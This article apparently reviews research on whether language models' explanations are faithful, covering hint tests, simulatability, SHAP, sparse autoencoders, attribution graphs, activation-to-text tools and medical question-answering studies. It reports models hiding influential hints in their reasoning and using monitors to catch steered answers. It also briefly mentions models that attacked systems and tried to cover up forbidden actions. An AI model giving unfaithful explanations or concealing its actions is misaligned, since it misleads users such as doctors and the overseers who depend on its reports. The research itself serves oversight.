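A useful explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do with a similar case. If the explanation gives age as the reason a patient was classified as at risk, a reader should be better able to predict the model's answer for a younger patient. Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer make such predictions. It can be measured without editing the model's chain of thought or inspecting its internals.

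Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. They took most of the cases from tables of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The second case in each pair was a counterfactual, a version of the first that differed in at most two features. Nearly all the counterfactuals were also real records, which avoided the impossible patients that automatic editing can create.

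Five language models, some of which were also among the 18 tested, served as observers. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted the answer to the second. It then predicted again with the tested model's explanation in view. The researchers calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

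$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is $(0.79 - 0.70)/(1 - 0.70) = 0.30$, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 95% to 96.5% gives the same score, but it adds far fewer correct predictions and is harder to distinguish from chance.

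All 18 models' explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%. The result held when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain information about how current models behave, and it comes from cases without trick hints. The gains were modest in absolute terms, between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. They also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

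Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers read it and predicted the wrong answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates among the smallest models and a rate of around 7% for leading models. In one dilemma about a vehicle, carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which showed that it was not applying the principle it had stated.

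In the income task, misleading explanations were more common than usual when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. These results do not support the suspicion, raised by the cases above, that models hide social bias behind neutral reasons.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help an observer as much as the model's own, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. In the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

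The researchers attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent, but a model given only the case and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the same predictive value. The advantage also need not come from self-observation, because a model that tends to give cholesterol great weight may also tend to mention it, without any access to what determined a particular answer.

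Simulatability measures something users care about, but it averages over many cases. A doctor cannot tell from a 35% gain whether the explanation on the screen is one of the misleading ones. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may be too weak for safety-critical uses. Their main experiments also used only short descriptions, yes-or-no answers and models with no evident incentive to mislead.

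### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

In a hint test, every chain that omits an influential hint counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it. They then applied two of the other tests to those chains, and the results indicate that a chain can omit the hint and still affect the answer. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. For one of the models, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied.

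To find out how much of the hint's influence passes through the chain, they used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect between a direct path and a path through something in between. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain that the model writes for it. Adding the hint gives a new prompt $x_h$ and a new chain $c_h$. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

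$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right] \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but keeping the new chain gives 0.30, an indirect effect of 0.20. In this invented case, the chain has more influence than the hint has on its own, even if it never mentions the hint.

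The professor's opinion had an indirect effect, through the chain, on every set of questions, but the balance between direct and indirect effects depended on the form of the hint. When the prompt contained a labelled answer key, the direct effect generally dominated, as expected if the model copies the answer and then writes reasoning to match. When the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the correct options in the examples, more of the influence passed through the chain. Results were less uniform in larger models. When the prompt contained the answer key, the chains Qwen3-32B wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

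Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They had each model write 128 chains per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ chains acknowledges the hint. If $n$ chains end in the hinted answer and $c$ of those acknowledge the hint, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor's opinion, one small model reached nearly 0.9 at 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the answer key or the black squares, extra chains made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model that was unable to report the hint would not start doing so in later attempts.

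Sampling more chains can raise the score even if the model is no more likely to acknowledge the hint in any one of them. If 10 of 100 chains acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.10 for a single chain but 0.84 for 16. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if acknowledgements occurred at random, the scores should rise for every kind of hint. But the flat results for the other hints don't rule out chance, because a model that almost never mentions an answer key will score near zero however many chains it writes. The experiment does show that some models can report an influence they usually leave out, but a doctor who receives one chain still has only the single-chain chance of seeing it.

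Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. They don't say how much would be acceptable. Their completeness condition is a better answer to the objection, because a hint that reverses the answer is a critical cause by any reasonable standard.

### Why tests disagree about the same explanation

Suppose the colleague's note determined the model's answer in the pneumonia case, and the model would have recommended amoxicillin without it. The chain of thought cites the allergy and never mentions the note. Four testers could then get the following results.

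| Test | What the tester does | What the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Runs the case with and without the note | Recommends doxycycline only with the note | Unfaithful, because the chain omits the note |
| Step ablation | Edits the chain to say that she has no allergy | Switches to amoxicillin | Faithful, because the answer depends on the step |
| Causal mediation | Removes the note but keeps the chain | Still favours doxycycline | The chain carries some of the note's influence |
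| Simulatability | Has an observer predict the answer for another allergic patient, whose note suggests amoxicillin | Recommends amoxicillin, when the observer expected doxycycline | Misleading |

These findings are consistent with each other. The stated step affected the answer, but the note had shaped the step, and a reader who relied on the explanation would be wrong about the next patient. The research literature uses the word "faithful" for all these findings, which makes the tests look like competing measurements of the same quantity.

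Findings on model size also appear to conflict. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought, while Mayne and colleagues found that, in the Qwen 3 family, larger models' explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour. Both results can be true, because a model that no longer needs to write out its steps may still accurately describe the criteria behind its decisions.

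Tests also disagree about the same explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite verdicts on 36% to 54% of explanations for one set of questions, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that the researchers expected to differ in faithfulness, and one of its own metrics ranked them in the opposite order from the others. The researchers concluded that this metric was unreliable on its own.

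A developer therefore cannot train a model to improve one faithfulness score and assume that the model's explanations have become more faithful in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one metric may not carry over to others. In its experiments, tests based on editing the text and tests based on changing the weights were related, but the relationship was not the same in both directions.

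These tests are hard to validate because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to check them against. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and said they therefore could not say how much weight each of their own tests deserved.

### When the answer changes by itself

All these tests compare a model's answers, which can change for reasons unrelated to the test. Suppose a model recommends doxycycline in nine out of ten runs of the same prompt and amoxicillin in the tenth. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, because $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. A tester who ran the model once before deleting a step and once afterwards would record an effect in 18% of trials even if the step did nothing.

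Many researchers reduce this problem by making the model always choose its most probable next token. Young did so, as did Tutek and colleagues. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it examines only one of the chains that users might receive under normal settings. The model also remains sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can alter an answer, and that merely asking for an explanation can affect a model's accuracy. In a hint test, some models may therefore switch to the suggested option because the prompt is longer or different, rather than because they followed the hint. Their chains would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though its suggestion did not influence the answer.

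A fairer test would repeat each version of the prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears. It would also include edits of the same length that change nothing relevant, to show how much the answers vary anyway. This would multiply the computation needed, especially for unlearning, which already requires an altered copy of the model for every sentence.

The same variation limits scores in simulatability tests, because no explanation can help an observer predict a random choice. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by running them repeatedly. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have gained 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains from the explanations were 35.6% and 34.9%. Chance therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

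## Can tools that look inside the model give a better account?

In most of the tests so far, researchers infer a model's reasons from what it writes. They can also score each part of the prompt for its influence on the output or, with the right access, examine the model's activations. These methods do not depend on the model's ability to observe its own computation. But a person still has to turn the resulting numbers into a statement about the decision, and that step can introduce new errors.

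### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A feature attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. LIME, one of the best-known methods, deletes random parts of the prompt, records how the output changes and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores, and the sum is an example of the simpler function $g$ that Atakishiyev and colleagues define. Gradient methods instead calculate how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly.

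Some researchers also treat attention weights as importance scores, because they show how strongly one token draws on another. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction, although they tested an older kind of network. In transformers, the numbers at each position mix information from several tokens after the first layer, so strong attention to the position of "allergy" does not prove that the model was using that word.

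SHAP has a firmer mathematical basis. It uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the pneumonia patient's record contains three items of interest: the allergy entry, the colleague's note and her age. Suppose also that the model gives doxycycline a probability of 30% without any of them and 96% with all three. SHAP adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in probability that each item produces across those orders.

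| Order in which the items are added | Rise from the allergy entry | Rise from the note | Rise from age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, note, age | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Allergy, age, note | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Note, allergy, age | 18 | 48 | 0 |
| Note, age, allergy | 12 | 48 | 6 |
| Age, allergy, note | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| Age, note, allergy | 12 | 48 | 6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **36** | **27** | **3** |

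For a set $F$ of $n$ items, the general formula for the score of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when it sees only the items in $S$. The scores always add up to the total rise, here 66 points. Three items require eight versions of the prompt, but 30 would require more than a billion, so practical software estimates the scores from a sample.

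A doctor could easily take the allergy entry's score of 36 to mean that the probability would fall from 96% to 60% without the entry. It would fall only to 84%, because the note would still point to doxycycline. Deleting both would lower it to 36%. The Shapley values divide the credit correctly by their own rules, but they do not measure how much the probability would change if the entry alone were removed, which is what the doctor is likely to want to know.

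The scores are harder to interpret for language models. In "no history of penicillin allergy", the first word reverses the meaning of the rest. Shapley values split this joint effect among the words, which hides that it comes from their combination. The example also had only one number to explain, whereas a model that writes a 300-word treatment plan computes new probabilities for every token. The words that influenced the choice of drug may differ from those that influenced the dose. For later tokens, the scores may attribute much of the effect to the model's own earlier text, which would also need explaining.

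The tester must also decide how to remove an item, a choice known as the baseline. Deleting the allergy entry leaves the patient's allergies unknown, while replacing it with "no known allergies" implies that amoxicillin is safe. Neither baseline is wrong, but they can give different scores for the same answer. The result can also depend on the method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often differed on which features mattered most and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

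### What the impossibility results prove

Better software cannot remove all these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, have both properties. Their theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

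Suppose an observer sees only the scores and must say whether raising a patient's temperature reading would make the model more likely to recommend admission. Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. If the observer is guaranteed to recognise 80% of the cases where the answer is yes, they can be guaranteed to recognise at most 20% of the cases where it is no.

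This worst-case result does not show that SHAP is misleading on most real models, and it does not cover plain gradients, which lack completeness. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved a narrower result about classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, when every combination of inputs is equally likely. For some of these classifiers, irrelevant features receive nonzero scores while relevant ones receive zero. They called a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of input values that is enough to fix the prediction.

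Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the pneumonia case, that means running it with the allergy entry, the note or both deleted. This takes less computation than SHAP and answers the doctor's question directly, but it tests only the changes someone thought to make.

### Reading and altering activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal activations and connections to find the computation behind its outputs. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To build a probe for penicillin allergy, a researcher collects the activations $h$ from many records, labels each record as allergic or not, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

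$$p(\text{allergy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the allergic patients and low for the others. If the probe works on new records, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The model may still ignore that information when it chooses a drug, and the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies allergies in the data.

Activation patching tests whether the information has an effect. The researcher runs the model on a record with the allergy entry and saves its activations, then runs it on an otherwise identical record without the allergy. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. Suppose doxycycline has a probability of 90% in the first run, 30% in the second and 75% after the patch. The patch has restored

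$$\frac{0.75 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.75$$

or three-quarters of the difference, so that part of the network can carry much of the allergy's influence. Repeating the test across layers and positions gives a map of where the information travels. Spare routes can distort the map, just as they distort deletion tests, and a patched network may be in a state that no real prompt would produce.

Both tools test a concept that the researcher chose in advance. They would not reveal that a model relied on something nobody suspected.

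### From mixed neurons to an attribution graph

A researcher looking for unsuspected concepts might start with the network's individual units, called neurons. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

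A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second, simpler network that converts the activations $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d a + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

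The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, while the second penalises using many entries of $a$ at once. Researchers call these entries features. To label one, they look at the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that activates on descriptions of rashes after antibiotics and on warnings on drug charts might get the label "drug allergy", but the label is a person's or another model's interpretation.

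Features alone do not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show these links. Its method replaces some of the model's layers with a transcoder, a related tool that predicts what those layers would output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand to make the diagram small enough to read.

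The replacement does not reproduce the original model perfectly. Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed. A graph can therefore show that information from an allergy entry reached the answer without explaining why the model attended to that entry rather than another.

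The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They consider changes in the output the most important evidence, because their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features.

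### A diagnosis traced inside the model

One of their cases is a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its answer was "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

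The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the graph shows that features for the condition became active before the model answered. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features, and the other findings had weaker effects. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active.

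When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other signs switched off too. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that an internal representation of preeclampsia determined the original answer.

In its self-explanation, the model had also written that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign, so its stated reason was faithful on this point. The graph added the relative weight of the findings and the rival diagnosis, which would both help a doctor judge the recommendation. It also provided a causal test, which the self-explanation could not.

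In another, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could indicate a heart attack or a related emergency. Features for such emergencies contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from the man's listed symptoms. The question was medically excellent, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis or had been influenced by the danger of a heart attack.

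Anthropic's researchers describe the preeclampsia case as a single brief study that does not justify trusting medical answers without human experts. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and a patient's record can run to thousands.

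### How far can anyone trust the features?

A convincing feature may be weak evidence of what the model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in AI, where feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

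A random network has learned nothing about medicine, so any medical explanation of its activations comes from the data, the method or the person interpreting them. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. The preeclampsia finding is stronger evidence than a feature label alone, because suppressing the features changed the answer in a way that made medical sense. Still, the experiment does not rule out other mechanisms missing from the graph.

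Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is two years old and rests on an extrapolation, but it shows why a small reconstruction error can matter. The lost information might include rare medical knowledge that hardly affects the average score.

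Practical tests also gave mixed results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially on data unlike the training examples. Later that year, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

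In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls these two directions its poles. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If these results hold up, researchers could study the original network and avoid the errors of a replacement model. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still need to work out how thousands of them combined to produce a particular recommendation.

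### Translating activations into sentences

Some tools introduced in 2026 produce words directly. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, which they present as preliminary work. A word such as "preeclampsia" is easier to read than a list of activations, but it does not show how the concept affected the answer.

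Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and trained a system to write whole passages. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations from one position in a text and writes a description of them. The second sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

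$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation is missing from the rebuilt activations.

The descriptions have helped developers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language before it had written any of its answer in it. The researchers followed up this hypothesis and confirmed it when they found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

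The descriptions also contain false statements, often about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but may invent details. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about other details. When a model recommends a drug, the theme might be "allergy", but the detail that matters is which drug caused the reaction.

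A description can score well on reconstruction and still contain such errors, because nothing in the training requires it to be true. Before the main training, the first copy practises on summaries written by another Claude model. When researchers repeated the procedure on a small open model with deliberately false summaries, the finished system explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the normal version. Fewer than 1% of its claims were true of the text, against about 8% for the normal version, which was itself much less accurate than the system for Opus 4.6. This shows that two networks can pass information through sentences that would mislead a human reader.

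Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. In one example, Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, converted the edit back into activations and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In a harder test, automated investigators had to find out why a model with a deliberately planted fault misbehaved. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that investigators with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as those without it. That is a large improvement for developers who can follow up many leads, but the success rate is too low to support a single clinical decision.

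### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. On December 3, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to help monitor its models in operation.

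Tools that look inside the model have also become more urgently needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its chain of thought may miss more. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers investigating such incidents need to know what the model represented internally when it acted and which parts of its situation caused its decision.

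Lindsey says that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if many of its warnings are wrong, provided that someone checks them and other safeguards catch what it misses. An explanation in a patient's record, however, has to be right about that patient. The change of priorities so far brings developers closer to detecting certain kinds of misbehaviour, but it does not guarantee a reliable account of each decision.

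### Who can run these tools?

Most hospitals and airlines that use a leading commercial model send it text over the internet and receive text back. They can delete parts of a prompt and run it again, and they can estimate LIME or Shapley scores if they pay for enough runs. But they cannot calculate gradients, train a probe or patch activations, because these methods need access to the model's internals.

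This restriction matters most for the errors that are hardest to see. A model can give a coherent explanation that leaves out a shortcut it took, as one did when adding 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues point out that only someone with access to the model's internals can detect such a shortcut.

An organisation could run an open model on its own computers instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished translators for several popular open models. But Anthropic notes that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Findings about an open model may also not apply to a closed one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about Cammarata's results on neurons, but expects at least some of that work to carry over.

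The developer of a closed model could run the tools and pass on the results. The hospital would then depend on the developer to choose representative cases and report the failures. Attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight for roughly three-quarters of the prompts tried, and the developer would have to report those cases too.

### Models built to be easier to inspect

Developers can train a network to have fewer connections, rather than trying to simplify it after training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept nearly all of a model's weights at zero during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them without building a replacement model.

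One of their tasks was to finish a piece of text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found first detects the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention step then copies this information to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. The researchers tested such circuits by checking that the model could still do the task with everything else removed, but could not do it with the circuit removed. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall prediction performance.

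The researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplified its circuits but also made it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. Leading models have many billions, and recommending an antibiotic requires far more knowledge than matching a quotation mark.

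Gao and colleagues also tried linking a small sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that researchers could use the sparse model's readable circuit to study the ordinary model. In early experiments on simple tasks, they could change the ordinary model's behaviour in predictable ways. Developers could in principle build such a link for one narrow but important part of a medical model, such as how it handles drug allergies, without having to make the whole model sparse.

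## How faithful are the reasons models give for medical answers?

Most researchers who test medical explanations change the prompt and check how the answer changes. They usually use multiple-choice exam questions, often from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on three widely used commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Newer versions have since replaced all three. In the first test, the models answered 86% to 92% of 100 MedQA questions correctly, so their explanations usually supported the right answer. That makes it harder for a reader to notice an unfaithful explanation.

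### Following a wrong suggestion

The clearest result came from a hint test. The researchers added a line to each question stating that one option was correct, and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer. When the hint was right, the models chose the suggested option at least 99% of the time. When it was wrong, ChatGPT still chose it for 74% of the questions, Claude for 80% and Gemini for 85%, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%.

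A search for phrases such as "based on the hint" found almost no acknowledgements from ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude acknowledged 51 of the 100 wrong hints, but it followed them equally often whether or not it mentioned them. It acknowledged none of the correct hints. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 rarely mentioned helpful hints in Cornish and Rogers' logic puzzles.

The hint looked like information from whoever set the question, so relying on it was somewhat reasonable. The phrase search could also miss acknowledgements of the hint that were worded differently. Even so, a doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer, with no mention of the hint that produced it.

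Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the answer-position test that had misled GPT-3.5. Their prompt contained three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B. The models then wrongly chose B for only 1% or 2% of the questions, and no explanation mentioned position. This omission is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because position had no visible influence on the answers. Gemini's accuracy rose from 87% to 97% in the condition meant to mislead it and fell to 80% in the one meant to help, but a preference for B cannot explain changes in those directions. These changes may reflect variation in the answers between runs or with the order of the options.

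*MedOmni-45°* (2025) had already applied hint tests to medicine, using seven models and seven hint conditions. It scored the models on how accurately they answered, whether they acknowledged the hint and how well they resisted misleading hints. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model balanced safety and performance well.

A patient's record can mislead a model with a false fact, such as an old misdiagnosis copied from note to note, or with somebody's unsupported opinion. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two on 8,627 questions. They added either an invented clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, another language model judged whether the response mentioned the added text. A person who labelled 100 of these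 items almost always agreed with that model's judgements.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after an invented clinical claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

An opinion without reasons misled all three models more than false evidence did, and they mentioned it less often. Such an opinion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 points more often when it was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when attributed to the patient. The colleague's note in the pneumonia case is therefore close to the worst combination, since it would strongly influence a model's answer but probably go unmentioned.

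GPT-5.4 followed the invented claim in only 2% of the responses that did not mention it, but followed the assertion in 61% of the responses that left it out. Since 87% of responses in the assertion condition omitted the assertion, the model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the assertion in roughly half of all responses in that condition ($0.87 \times 0.61 \approx 0.53$).

The two open models disclosed far more in their chains of thought, which omitted the added text in at most 19% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad then asked a weaker model to spot answers steered by something other than the clinical evidence. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. Given a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78% of GPT-OSS-120B's steered answers when it read the chains of thought. When it read final responses, it caught at most 32% of any model's steered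 answers. The researchers wrote the description after studying the same data, so it may work less well on new cases.

Even a monitor that catches 78% of steered answers would give a hospital many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 answers were steered, the monitor would flag about 16 of them along with 49 normal ones, and someone would have to check all 65. A hospital using GPT-5.4 would not have the chain of thought to give the monitor.

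Some chains never mentioned the added text but still led to the wrong answer. The researchers took 40 of these from the small DeepSeek model, cut each one at several points, attached the opening part to the original question and let the model finish it. After an invented clinical claim, the wrong answer became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through the chain. After a bare assertion, this happened almost three-quarters of the way through. A doctor might therefore read a long stretch of reasonable argument before an unexplained turn. But the researchers had no ordinary chains for comparison, and the final answer may become likely only late in those as well.

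### Removing the clues a model cites

In their ablation test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these replacements changed ChatGPT's answer, compared with 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini. The researchers concluded that the answers often did not depend on the stated steps.

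This procedure edits the question and leaves the model's reasoning alone. It tests whether the answer needs a phrase that the model quoted, not whether the written step helped to produce the answer. In the researchers' example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. They redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the clue largely remained, since the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

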